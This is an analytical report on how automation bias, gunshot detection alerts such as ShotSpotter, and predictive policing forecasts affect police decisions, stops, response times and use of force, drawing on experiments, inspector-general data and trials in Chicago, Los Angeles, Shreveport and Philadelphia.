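A quick look at the scene may not change a person's agreement with the machine's assessment, because it may cover only what the machine got right, as Sergeant Kim's did. A useful check has to cover what the machine could have got wrong.

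### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so the percentages in the last column can't be ranked against one another.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy without advice | Could they check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 members of the public | 72% and 65% | No | Reversed 58% and 67% of disputed identifications |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | 53% in practice | In the easier rounds | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
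| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | 77% in practice | Yes, in the rounds analysed | Followed 8% of wrong AI advice |
| Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | No right answer | Only against their own experience | Trusted advice more if it fitted police judgement |

Whether people could check the machine's assessment probably explains much of the difference in how often they followed it. How sure people feel also matters, and seems to matter more than how accurate they are. The adults in the aircraft survey were less accurate than the people in the drone exercise, yet they apparently deferred less. They had a rule about wings and tails, which may have given them a reason to stand by their answers even when they applied it badly.

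Expertise appears to reduce automation bias, though perhaps only on familiar tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weaker among experts doing their own real work. Patrol officers' expertise may not protect them in the same way, because it covers how burglars flee but not how a neural network confuses a phone with a pistol.

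It is uncertain whether time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. People in the aircraft survey changed their answers slightly more in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter deadlines with better-hidden aircraft, so the cause is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who read tissue samples, describes the wider evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. An officer with half a second to decide may respond differently from a verifier with two minutes.

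The hardest gap to fill in this research is how people respond to a machine's assessment when someone could really be hurt. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and people took the exercise seriously, but nobody was in danger. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose. It isn't clear how that wariness would affect an officer who has just received a gun alert. Distrust of the software might lead the officer to look again, but fear of being shot might lead the same officer to draw a gun in case the software is right. To find out which matters more, researchers would need to put trained officers in realistic danger, vary the accuracy of a machine's alert and record what force the officers used, which none of these experiments did.

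### What repeated false alarms do to trust

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites experiments in which frequent false alarms lowered people's trust, so they responded more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

The reliability of warnings doesn't always affect whether people follow them. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports an experiment on spotting road hazards in which participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were highly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite very different numbers of false alarms.

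Guards who use weapon detectors have many chances to lose trust in them. In the invented warehouse where 3 of 200 camera alerts involved a weapon, a guard who handles 20 alerts has about a 74% chance of never seeing a real one. Some loss of trust is justified, since most of the alerts are wrong, but it becomes dangerous when the guard stops looking at the pictures.

School safety staff in Baltimore County have seen many false alerts, which may teach them to doubt the system. Patrol officers may need that lesson more, but an officer might respond to only one such alert in a year and have no reason to doubt it. The staff who verify alerts could therefore trust the system too little, while the officers who respond to them trust it too much.

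A more accurate detector would produce fewer false alarms, but its reviewers could miss a larger share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, a detector is wrong in 900 of 1,000 alerts and sceptical reviewers catch 95% of the false ones, so police respond to 45 false alarms. A better detector is wrong in only 100 of 1,000 alerts, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch just half of the false ones, so police respond to 50. For this reason, a department should keep measuring how well its reviewers catch false alarms after it upgrades its software.

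Volcano warnings pose a similar problem because most precautionary alerts are not followed by an eruption. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people stop complying fastest when they treat each alert as a yes-or-no prediction and it turns out to be wrong. Being open about uncertainty can preserve trust. The same may be true of gun alerts, although a volcano observatory usually has more time to explain an alert than a dispatcher.

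### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

Some laws require organisations to counter automation bias, but the evidence on how to do so is patchy. The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its recommendations, but this is one of the less reliable ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews this research and notes that explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. In five studies with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone. By that standard, "metal object, 87% match" is a poor explanation, because the guard still can't see the object.

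The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. A verifier who can confirm an alert with one click but has to fill in a form to cancel it will probably confirm too many false alerts.

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three versions failed in an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Of the countermeasure tests described here, that one is the closest to police threat assessment, so its result deserves particular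 weight.

The drone exercise also suggests that committing to an answer first isn't enough to keep people from deferring to a machine. Its participants answered and rated their confidence before the robot gave its assessment, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Committing early may help mainly when people can recheck the evidence, such as an image still on the screen.

Gun-detection reviewers can't easily judge an image before knowing the software's assessment, because they normally see only images it has flagged. A vendor could get independent judgements by mixing in unflagged images, including some with real guns, and not telling reviewers which images were flagged. The vendor would also learn how often reviewers cancel alerts for real guns and how often they miss guns that the software missed.

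Holbrook and colleagues suggest making AI advice available only on request. That could suit a risk score, which an officer might look up after forming a view of the person, but it makes no sense for a gunshot alert, which is meant to tell police about something they don't know.

The most encouraging evidence is for training, since West Point cadets followed wrong advice at a low rate, but no experiment here randomly assigned people to be trained. A police department could do this cheaply by giving half its officers an hour of training on the system's actual false alarms, including the pictures that fooled experienced reviewers, and then testing all of them on a mixture of right and wrong alerts. The test should count both wrong alerts followed and right alerts rejected, because officers who had learned to reject every alert would score perfectly if only the wrong ones counted.

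## What gunshot detectors change in police behaviour

Gunshot detectors send police to many places where nobody has phoned to report gunfire, and a small share of those trips end in stops and pat-downs. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the alerts lead to more force, police shootings or complaints. Existing studies cover only stops and arrests, where an alert seems to have about the same effect as a phone call reporting gunfire. Some Chicago officers have also cited an area's history of alerts to justify stopping people when no alert had just come in, and studies that match stops to alerts can easily miss these stops.

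### How the sensors find a shot

Most of the recent research is about ShotSpotter, the market leader. The company installs about 20 microphones per square mile, or roughly one every 360 metres. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is 170 metres closer to it. A sound that leaves point x at time t₀ reaches sensor i at

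tᵢ = t₀ + |x − sᵢ| / c

where sᵢ is the sensor's position and c is the speed of sound. Nobody knows t₀, but subtracting one sensor's time from another's removes it. Each pair of sensors then narrows the source down to a curve, and the curves from three or more sensors usually cross at one point. Echoes cause errors, because a sound that bounces off a building arrives late and seems to come from farther away.

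Gunshot detectors locate gunfire quite precisely. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) cites field tests that put the error at 10 to 25 metres. In Kansas City, the locations given by alerts and by 911 callers were on average 132 metres apart, and fewer than half of the pairs were on the same stretch of street. If the sound was gunfire, an officer sent by an alert therefore usually starts closer to where the gun was fired than one sent by a 911 call.

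The company's reviewers have checked the recordings since 2011, when they took over the job from police departments. They can note the rough calibre of the gun and whether the shooter is moving. They have only sound to go on, so they can direct officers to a location but can't tell them whom to look for.

### Why nobody agrees on the error rate

SoundThinking's website has claimed 97% accuracy across all its customers from 2019 to 2021, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, note that nobody had independently tested those figures. Chicago's Office of Inspector General found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of 50,176 alerts, or 9.1%. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group that opposed the system in court, similarly found no gun crime in 89% of deployments during an overlapping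 period (OPB, *Chicago will drop controversial ShotSpotter gunfire detection system Portland considered*, 2024).

The 9.1% is probably a little low even as a measure of what police found, because its denominator includes 8,346 alerts with no outcome code. Many of these may be duplicates, since the Inspector General counted a similar number of alerts, 8,379, that the city had tagged as duplicates. Police found evidence after 10.9% of the alerts that had a code.

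Neither the company's figure nor its critics' measures how often the system is wrong. An unconfirmed alert can still be correct, and a department that reports an error only when it can prove one will report very few, because officers can rarely prove that a noise was a firework. The true share of false alarms in Chicago could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

An early study of St. Louis, which Piza and colleagues cite, found ballistic evidence after about 2% of alerts, compared with 17% of 911 calls about shots. In Kansas City, calls about shots in the area with sensors were 18% more likely to be classified as "unfounded", though the National Institute of Justice, which funded the research, gives 15% in its summary. These results could mean that the sensors raise more false alarms than human callers do. They could also mean that the sensors detect more of the gunfire that leaves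 no ballistic evidence, since people may be more likely to call when someone has been hit.

A missing 911 call doesn't prove that an alert was false, because people leave a lot of real gunfire unreported. Defenders of the detectors often say that people report only about 12% of gunfire, but that figure is shaky because it comes from counting every alert as a real gunshot. If only half of the alerts were real, and nobody called about the others, people would have reported 24% of the gunfire. A study of another vendor's sensors in two Virginia cities partly avoids this problem by counting only alerts where police found physical evidence of a shot. In one city 39% of these alerts had a matching 911 call, and in the other 43% did. People may therefore report more gunfire than the company suggests.

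Missed shots are even harder to count, since a shot that neither a sensor nor a person reports leaves no record. Chicago's contract required the system to detect at least 90% of outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire above .25 calibre. Type Investigations (2024) and a local newspaper compared alerts with police records from January 2023 to August 2024. They found no alert for more than 20% of the shootings and reckless discharges in the covered area, including at least 180 gun homicides. Some of those shots may have been indoors or from small-calibre guns, so this doesn't prove a breach of contract. But officers shouldn't treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nobody fired.

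### More trips and quicker arrivals

An experiment in Philadelphia gives the clearest evidence that gunshot sensors create extra police work. Researchers placed sensors at 17 surveillance-camera sites and used another 17 as a comparison, with the sites assigned partly at random. Over eight months, police responses to gunfire near the sensors rose by 259%, with no significant rise in confirmed shootings, according to Piza and colleagues' review. The sensors weren't ShotSpotter's, so the figure may not apply to that system, but an older study of a system in Dallas found an increase of 287%.

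Piza and colleagues then looked at what officers do on these trips. They used location data from patrol cars in Kansas City and Chicago to compare responses to alerts with responses to 911 calls about shots:

| | Kansas City, alerts | Kansas City, calls | Chicago, alerts | Chicago, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers stopped the car | 93.9% | 90.6% | 74.2% | 61.0% |
| Average distance from the reported spot | 36 m | 55 m | 26 m | 31 m |
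| Average time to scene | 267 s | 391 s | 139 s | 149 s |

Officers responding to gunshot detector alerts stopped more often, got closer to the scene and arrived sooner, though in Chicago they arrived only ten seconds sooner. Timing began only when a police car came within 500 metres of the scene, so the figures leave out most of the journey and any wait for a free officer.

Arriving sooner and closer to the shooting could make officers more or less likely to use force. They are more likely to meet the person who fired, which is the system's purpose but also makes the encounter more dangerous. They are also more likely to meet neighbours who came outside to see what happened. A precise location might let officers approach carefully instead of searching a whole block, but no study has checked whether they use it that way.

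### Stops and arrests after an alert

*Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (2024), a study of Chicago, comes closest to measuring coercion. It tested whether stops and arrests cluster in place and time around alerts, and around 911 calls about shots, more than chance would produce. They clustered significantly around both. The relative effect of alerts and calls was the same across racial groups in most comparisons, and the exceptions had no clear pattern.

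A real shooting can lead to both an alert and a stop, so stops clustered around alerts don't prove that the alerts caused them. Comparing alerts with calls reporting gunfire is more useful, because a shooting can also lead to both a call and a stop. The comparison suggests that Chicago officers treat alerts much as they treat calls from neighbours.

According to the National Institute of Justice's summary of the finding, sensor alerts did not lead to more enforcement than 911 calls. The comparison is per report, so the sensors can still raise the total number of stops by adding reports.

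The Inspector General's review gives more detail on what officers did after the 1,056 alerts that led to a documented stop:

| At least one | Alerts | Share of alerts with a stop | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat-down | 825 | 78% | 1.6% |
| Search | 342 | 32% | 0.7% |
| Arrest | 244 | 23% | 0.5% |
| Gun recovered | 152 | 14% | 0.3% |

When officers stopped someone after an alert, they usually patted down that person or a companion. A report of gunfire is a reason to think that somebody nearby is armed, but officers recovered a gun after fewer than one in five of the alerts that led to a pat-down. The review had no matching figures for 911 calls, so it can't show whether an alert makes a pat-down more likely. Many agencies would not record a pat-down as force, though it involves an officer touching a person who may be frightened or angry.

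One report in the review describes officers responding to an alert for a single shot beside a building. They stopped a man who walked out from beside it and noticed a large bulge in his back pocket, which turned out to be an open can of beer. They then found a pipe and a little crack cocaine, and arrested him for the drugs. Nothing in the report connects him to the shot. In another report, officers on their way to an alert stopped a speeding car nearby and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. Both men were close to where sensors had placed a gunshot, but the alerts contained no information about whether either man had a gun.

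### When past alerts become a reason to stop someone

The Inspector General also read a sample of 72 of the 1,366 stop reports that referred to ShotSpotter but matched no alert. In 13, officers were responding to a particular alert but had filed the stop under a different number. In 10 others, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they carried it out.

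If the sample is typical, around 190 of the 1,366 stops relied partly on alert history, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 320. That is far fewer than the 1,740 people officers stopped after a specific alert. The estimate also covers only officers who recorded their reasoning in words that a keyword search could find.

In one of the 10 stops, a man crossing the street gave officers the middle finger and swore at them. They noticed something heavy in the front pocket of his hoodie and wrote that they reasonably believed it might be a gun, because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby. They stopped him, patted him down and found no weapon. In another, officers approached a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb in an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications". They patted down the passenger, partly because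 of the area, and again found no weapon. Only one of the 10 stops led to an arrest, that of a man who had run from officers and thrown a gun onto a roof.

Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), being in a high-crime area isn't enough by itself to justify a stop, but officers may take it into account. A count of past gunshot alerts is weaker evidence of a high-crime area than its precision suggests, because it includes every alert nobody confirmed. A block near a busy motorcycle garage could build up a long alert history without anyone firing a gun, and there would be no alert history for gunfire on a block without sensors.

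This use of alerts may affect the use of force more than the response to any single alert does. An officer who hears "shots fired" expects danger for the next half hour, but one who has learned that a neighbourhood produces 20 alerts a week may expect guns there all the time, including during a traffic stop at noon. Taylor's experiment, described earlier, shows how strongly expecting a gun can affect officers, but it tested a message about one man. Whether a belief about a whole area has a similar effect is unknown.

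### Who lives under the sensors

Chicago installed ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts, mostly on the South and West Sides. Policing Insight reports that the covered area had about twice the non-white population of the rest of the city and a poverty rate about 50% higher. Gun crime rates there were up to 1.5 times as high.

Police leaders told the Associated Press that crime rates, not residents' race, decide where the sensors go (The Independent, 2024). The districts with the most gun violence did get sensors first, which supports their account. Community groups say the system sends officers into mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods for "often unnecessary and hostile encounters" (PBS, 2024). Both accounts can be true, because even if officers respond to every alert in the same way regardless of who is there, people who live under the sensors will meet more officers, and only they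 will be exposed to police responses to false alarms.

People who live near the sensors also get most of any benefit. One supporter of the system told OPB that ending it "robs these communities of yet another resource". The people most exposed to a mistaken stop are often also the most likely to be shot, so describing the sensors as only a burden or only a service to them is misleading.

### Slower responses to everyone else

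Officers looking for casings are unavailable for other emergencies. Topper and Ferrazares measured the effect on response times using the rollout in Chicago, where some districts got sensors months before others and 10 never did. They compared the change in response times after a district got sensors with the change over the same period in districts without them. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that response times in both groups would have changed by the same amount if no sensors had been installed.

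They looked at 911 calls with the highest ordinary priority, covering threats to life and other urgent events. After the sensors arrived:

- dispatchers took about a minute (23%) longer to send an officer
- officers arrived about two minutes (13%) later
- police were 9% less likely to make an arrest

An earlier draft, *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (2023), reports a 14% fall in arrests for calls about domestic battery. The explanation is the time officers spent on alerts. Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day, each occupying more than three officers for around 20 minutes, for a total of about 75 hours of police time a day. Response delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which is consistent with this explanation.

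About 45% of arrival times are missing, so the estimate of the dispatch delay is more reliable than that of the arrival delay. The city was also opening support centres in police districts at around the same time, which could have affected response times. Still, this is the strongest causal study of the system in Chicago (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026, *Journal of Human Resources*).

If police make fewer arrests on other calls, they may also use less force on those calls, because many struggles happen during arrests. The sensors could therefore increase force near alerts and reduce it elsewhere, with little change in the city's total. Less force elsewhere would not benefit a victim of domestic violence whose attacker had left before police arrived.

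### The company's reply

SoundThinking defends its gunshot detection system mainly by arguing that it speeds up police responses. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026), its chief executive, Ralph Clark, lists six evaluations that found faster responses with the system. One, by the economists Philip Cook and Adam Soliman, covers a 12-month pilot in Durham, North Carolina. The median response time in the pilot area improved by about 1.2 minutes more than in the rest of the city, and reports of gunfire more than doubled. The company presents the doubling as a benefit, and it may be one, but it also means that officers make many more trips expecting a gunman.

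Most of the listed studies measure response times to gunfire, while Topper and Ferrazares measured response times to other emergencies. Their results are compatible, because police can reach shootings faster by responding more slowly to other emergencies.

Faster responses to shootings can save lives. A study in Camden, New Jersey, found that police drove 36% of gunshot victims to hospital themselves when the case began with a detector alert, compared with 4% when it began with a 911 call, but it found no significant difference in deaths. The University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors, and estimated that the system saved about 85 lives a year. The estimate had only about a three-in-four chance of being right, well below the standard researchers normally use, but a city could reasonably give weight to even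 a chance of saving that many people.

Clark was responding to *Chicago After Shotspotter*, the UChicago Justice Project's analysis of what happened after Chicago switched the sensors off on 22 September 2024 (City of Chicago, 2024). The analysis found that responses to urgent calls other than gunshots became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that lost their sensors. Clark points out that responses also became 2 minutes faster in areas that never had sensors, so at most about 2.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. He also objects that the analysis compares summer with winter and leaves out gunshot calls.

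The point about the other areas is correct, but the complaint about gunshot calls is weaker because the question was whether officers reached *other* emergencies sooner. On the seasons, Clark's monthly figures for the gap in response times between areas with and without sensors don't fit either side's explanation well. Areas with sensors were 1.8 minutes slower in May and June 2024, but the gap had vanished by July, in the middle of summer and two months before the shutdown. It stayed small until December, when the areas that had lost their sensors became about 2.5 minutes faster. A single year of data can't show whether that was due to winter, the shutdown or something else. The 2.2-minute figure is close to Topper and Ferrazares' estimate, but it would be unwise to treat it as confirmation.

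Independent writers disagree about what the evidence means for cities. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that many studies are too imprecise to rule out small benefits that would justify the cost, and that results depend on whether a department has enough officers to respond. Eric Piza, who led the Chicago and Kansas City research, wrote in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that the evidence supported Chicago's decision to cancel ShotSpotter. His team found that police were 45% more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in the covered parts of the city, but found no reduction in shootings. Neither Piza nor the institute considers police use of force, which is relevant to the decision but has not been measured.

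### Two shootings in Chicago

In March 2021, Officer Eric Stillman killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in Little Village after responding to a ShotSpotter alert (The Trace, 2024). The alert was correct, since someone with Toledo had fired a gun. Stillman chased Toledo down an alley, and body-camera video showed the boy dropping a pistol and turning with empty hands less than a second before Stillman shot him. Mayor Brandon Johnson later cited the killing as a reason to drop ShotSpotter.

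In January 2024, officers responding to another alert came across a boy. According to an official statement quoted by HuffPost, one of them heard a loud bang while getting out of the car and fired towards him. The bang was a firework. The shot missed, and police found no weapon.

The two cases suggest different remedies. A more accurate detector would not have saved Toledo, because there had been a real gun. A rule about when to chase someone on foot, or more distance, might have helped. In the fireworks case, the officer seems to have heard what the alert had led them to expect, the same kind of mistake officers made in Taylor's simulator study. It isn't clear what set off the alert, but a false one could have led to the same outcome.

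Neither case can show how often alerts lead to shootings, or whether they make shootings more likely. People know about these two because of how they ended. The Chicago Police Department (2024) reported 213,555 ShotSpotter events from 2019 to the shutdown, and officers probably met nobody on most of them. To get a rate, researchers would have to count every shooting that followed an alert, including any that never made the news. To show that the alerts were responsible, they would also have to compare that rate with the rate for 911 calls about gunfire, since a caller could have sent Stillman to the same alley.

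### What is known about force

S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance, says in *ShotSpotter and the Misfires of Gunshot Detection Technology* that ShotSpotter increases the risk of police violence. This is plausible, because more armed responses create more chances for something to go wrong. The Inspector General raised a related worry, that officers sent by an alert know little about what they will find and may make poor decisions. But both are arguments about risk, and neither includes a count of how often officers used force.

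Chicago's records give a rough upper limit on how often police point a gun at someone after a ShotSpotter alert. Officers have to report each time they do this, whatever the reason for the call, and the department's reviewers sort the reports by the type of event that brought the officers there. The Chicago Police Department's *2022 Q1 Report* (2022) covers 614 such incidents in three months. Traffic stops were the most common type, with 183, followed by "person with a gun", with 118, so ShotSpotter alerts accounted for no more than 118. The city logged about 38,000 ShotSpotter events that year, or around 9,500 a quarter, which means officers pointed a gun after at most about one alert in 80.

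The true figure could be much lower, since 118 is only a ceiling. It could also be somewhat higher if officers responding to an alert stopped a passing car and the department filed the incident as a traffic stop. A rate close to one in 80 would not be reassuring, because it would mean more than 400 incidents a year, some of them after false alarms. Judging whether officers are quicker to draw after an alert would also require the same rate for 911 calls about gunfire.

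Cities are still buying the technology without this information. Detroit's council renewed its contract by five votes to four in June 2026 (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract in December (Buchanan, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, 2026). Chicago plans to test gunshot detection again and is revising the plan (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*). Chicago police already record the event type each time an officer points a gun, so from the first day of the test the city could publish how many times officers did so when responding to alerts and how many times when responding to 911 calls.

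## What crime forecasts and personal risk scores change in police behaviour

Crime forecasts change where police patrol, and personal risk scores change whom they visit, stop or approach with caution. No published trial of either tool appears to have counted how often officers used force. The closest evidence is about arrests. In Los Angeles, they roughly doubled in the small areas that forecasting software marked but did not rise across the police divisions as a whole. Commanders' instructions on how to use a forecast or score vary widely, and probably affect the use of force more than the accuracy of the prediction does.

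### How software forecasts where crime will happen

A place forecast starts with a map divided into squares about the size of a city block. The software estimates how much crime to expect in each square during the next shift or month, then marks the squares with the highest estimates for patrol.

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold a program that treats crimes a little like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of crime in a square at time t:

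λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, the tᵢ are the times of its past crimes, θ is the average number of further crimes each one triggers, and ω is the rate at which that effect fades. Suppose a square normally has one burglary every 50 days (μ = 0.02 a day), with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day. The day after a burglary, the expected rate is 0.038 a day, nearly double the background rate. A month later it has fallen to 0.021.

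Other programs use more kinds of data. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested HunchLab on patrol. The program could combine past crimes with the time of week, household incomes and the distance to schools. It built a long series of decision trees, each correcting mistakes made by the earlier ones. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, made their own model, described in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) by RAND, a research institute. Its seven inputs were three counts of past property crime, plus vandalism, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the presence of residents on probation or parole.

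All these programs learn from crimes that somebody reported or the police discovered. They therefore predict where police will record crime, which may not be where most of it happens.

### How patrols change the next forecast

Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Police have recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, but only because they used to patrol North more. The department has ten patrols, and each discovers ten crimes a month wherever it goes. The table shows the running totals if the department either divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crime or sends them all to the neighbourhood with the higher total.

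| Month | Proportional patrols: North / South | North's share | All patrols to the top area: North / South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | 60% | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 120 / 80 | 60% | 160 / 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 180 / 120 | 60% | 260 / 40 | 87% |
| 3 | 240 / 160 | 60% | 360 / 40 | 90% |

With proportional patrols, the records keep showing 50% more crime in North, no matter how much data the police collect. The error grows when the police send all patrols to the top area.

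Citizens' reports weaken this loop because people can report a crime even when no patrol is nearby. If residents of each neighbourhood also report 50 crimes a month, North's share under proportional patrols falls to 57% after one month and keeps falling towards the correct 50%. If all the patrols go to the top area, North's share still rises, but it levels off at 75%.

Ensign and colleagues proved that sending patrols in proportion to recorded crime can also cause runaway feedback when one area has slightly more crime than the other. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. If a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second. If residents' reports count as much as police discoveries, the second area gets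 53.6% of visits under their formula, close to its 52.4% share of crime. Reports helped less when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself with data from Oakland, California, and its forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

The loop should therefore be weakest for crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft, and strongest for those that police mostly find themselves, such as drug possession. But victims' reports are also incomplete. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Colombian survey in which victims reported 43% of crimes in Bogotá but only 22% in rural areas. Within the city, better-off residents were about twice as likely as poorer ones to report a crime. Police who relied on a forecast built on those reports would send too few patrols to poor neighbourhoods.

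The feedback loop does not always lead police to Black neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's crime records. In the simulation, police mostly became concentrated in White areas, especially downtown. Ordinary hot-spot maps, which mark places with many past crimes, also produced feedback loops. Bias grew faster in PredPol's forecasts than in the maps, but the forecasts were fairer and more accurate on average.

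A department can correct for the feedback loop without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues suggest leaving some of the crimes that officers discover out of the software's data, with a larger share left out where officers patrol more. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, the department would leave out 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% in the second. In simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. The simulations assumed that discovered and reported crimes reflect actual crime, and the method might not work where they don't.

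### What officers did in the marked areas

For 29 weeks in 2012, police in three Shreveport districts used crime forecast maps, while police in three others used maps of recent crime. The districts were assigned at random within matched pairs. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols against property crime. RAND found no evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts, but a trial with only six districts could easily have missed a modest benefit.

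The forecast maps overstated the risk of property crime. They showed a square in red if the model put the chance of at least one property crime there in the next month at 60% or more. When the department checked the model against crimes from late 2011, the actual rate for red squares was 25%. An officer who took the colour literally would have thought the risk was more than twice as high as it was.

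Commanders chose what officers did in the squares marked by the forecast of burglary and theft. In two districts, officers stopped people who seemed suspicious or were breaking minor rules, such as walking in the road where there was a pavement. They checked each person's name, arrested those with warrants, and asked others what they knew about local burglaries. In the third district, the commander believed that drugs drove the area's crime, so officers responded to the forecast by questioning truants and visiting people on parole.

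Officers in the forecast districts filled in 786 cards for such stops over seven months. Shreveport had not collected the cards systematically before, so nobody can say how many stops the forecasts added. The number of cards seems to have depended mainly on patrol time. Average monthly overtime fell by about two-thirds after August, and cards fell slightly more, from 191 a month to 54. RAND evaluated the effects on crime and costs, but not on the use of force.

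The Los Angeles trial gives better evidence about arrests. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial in three of the city's police divisions, where officers received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm like PredPol's chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and the division's crime analyst chose them on the others. Officers didn't know which method had been used.

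At an average level of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% on days when officers were given the algorithm's forecasts and by 3.5% on days when they were given the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, describes the algorithm's advantage as statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, are more cautious, even though Brantingham and Mohler had worked on the trial and helped to found PredPol. They say that the algorithm's drop was statistically distinguishable from zero and the analysts' was not, but that the estimates are too imprecise to show that one drop was larger than the other.

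They then compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

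The software therefore seems to have moved arrests into the boxes without adding to the total. If some of those arrests involved force, people in the boxes could have faced more of it without any change in the city's figures. The finding on race is reassuring only about the switch from analysts to software. The arrests could still be unfair if both sent officers to neighbourhoods that police already patrolled too heavily, because the racial shares of arrests would match in that case too.

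The study could not measure stops or searches. The department reported about 1.5 million public contacts a year, 1.6% of them arrests. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that stops rose while arrests stayed level, because the share of stops ending in arrest would have had to fall. But that share would fall if being in a marked box led officers to stop people on weaker grounds.

Philadelphia tested three ways for police to use crime forecasts. Researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In one group, commanders told officers at roll-call which three map squares the forecasting software, HunchLab, had picked. Two other groups did the same and added a car to patrol the squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The fourth group carried on as usual. The experiment covered property crime for three summer months in 2015, then violent crime for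 three months that winter.

Only the marked cars showed any sign of reducing crime. Property crime was 31% lower with them, but the plausible range ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise, so the result could easily be due to chance. Violent crime was too rare for a useful test. The published outcomes include only counts of crimes, not stops, arrests or use of force.

| | Shreveport | Los Angeles | Philadelphia |
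|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Forecasts or recent-crime maps, 3 districts each | Algorithm's or analysts' boxes, on random days in 3 divisions | 3 ways of using forecasts or normal policing, 5 districts each |
| Crime | No detectable difference | Fell by 7.4% or 3.5%, difference uncertain | Property crime 31% lower with marked cars, not significant |
| Stops | Counted only in forecast districts | Not measured | Not reported |
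| Arrests | Not compared | About doubled in boxes, no overall rise | Not reported |
| Force | Not measured | Not measured | Not reported |

### How often a forecast comes true

In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reporters Sankin and Mattu checked 23,631 forecasts that Geolitica made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, over ten months of 2018. Each forecast was for a particular type of crime at a particular place. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.5%, matched a crime that somebody later reported.

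The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) left out every forecast place that police had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime. It explains that only Plainfield supplied patrol records covering a long enough period. The exclusion was necessary, but it could make the software look worse than it was if officers had chosen to visit the places where crime was most likely.

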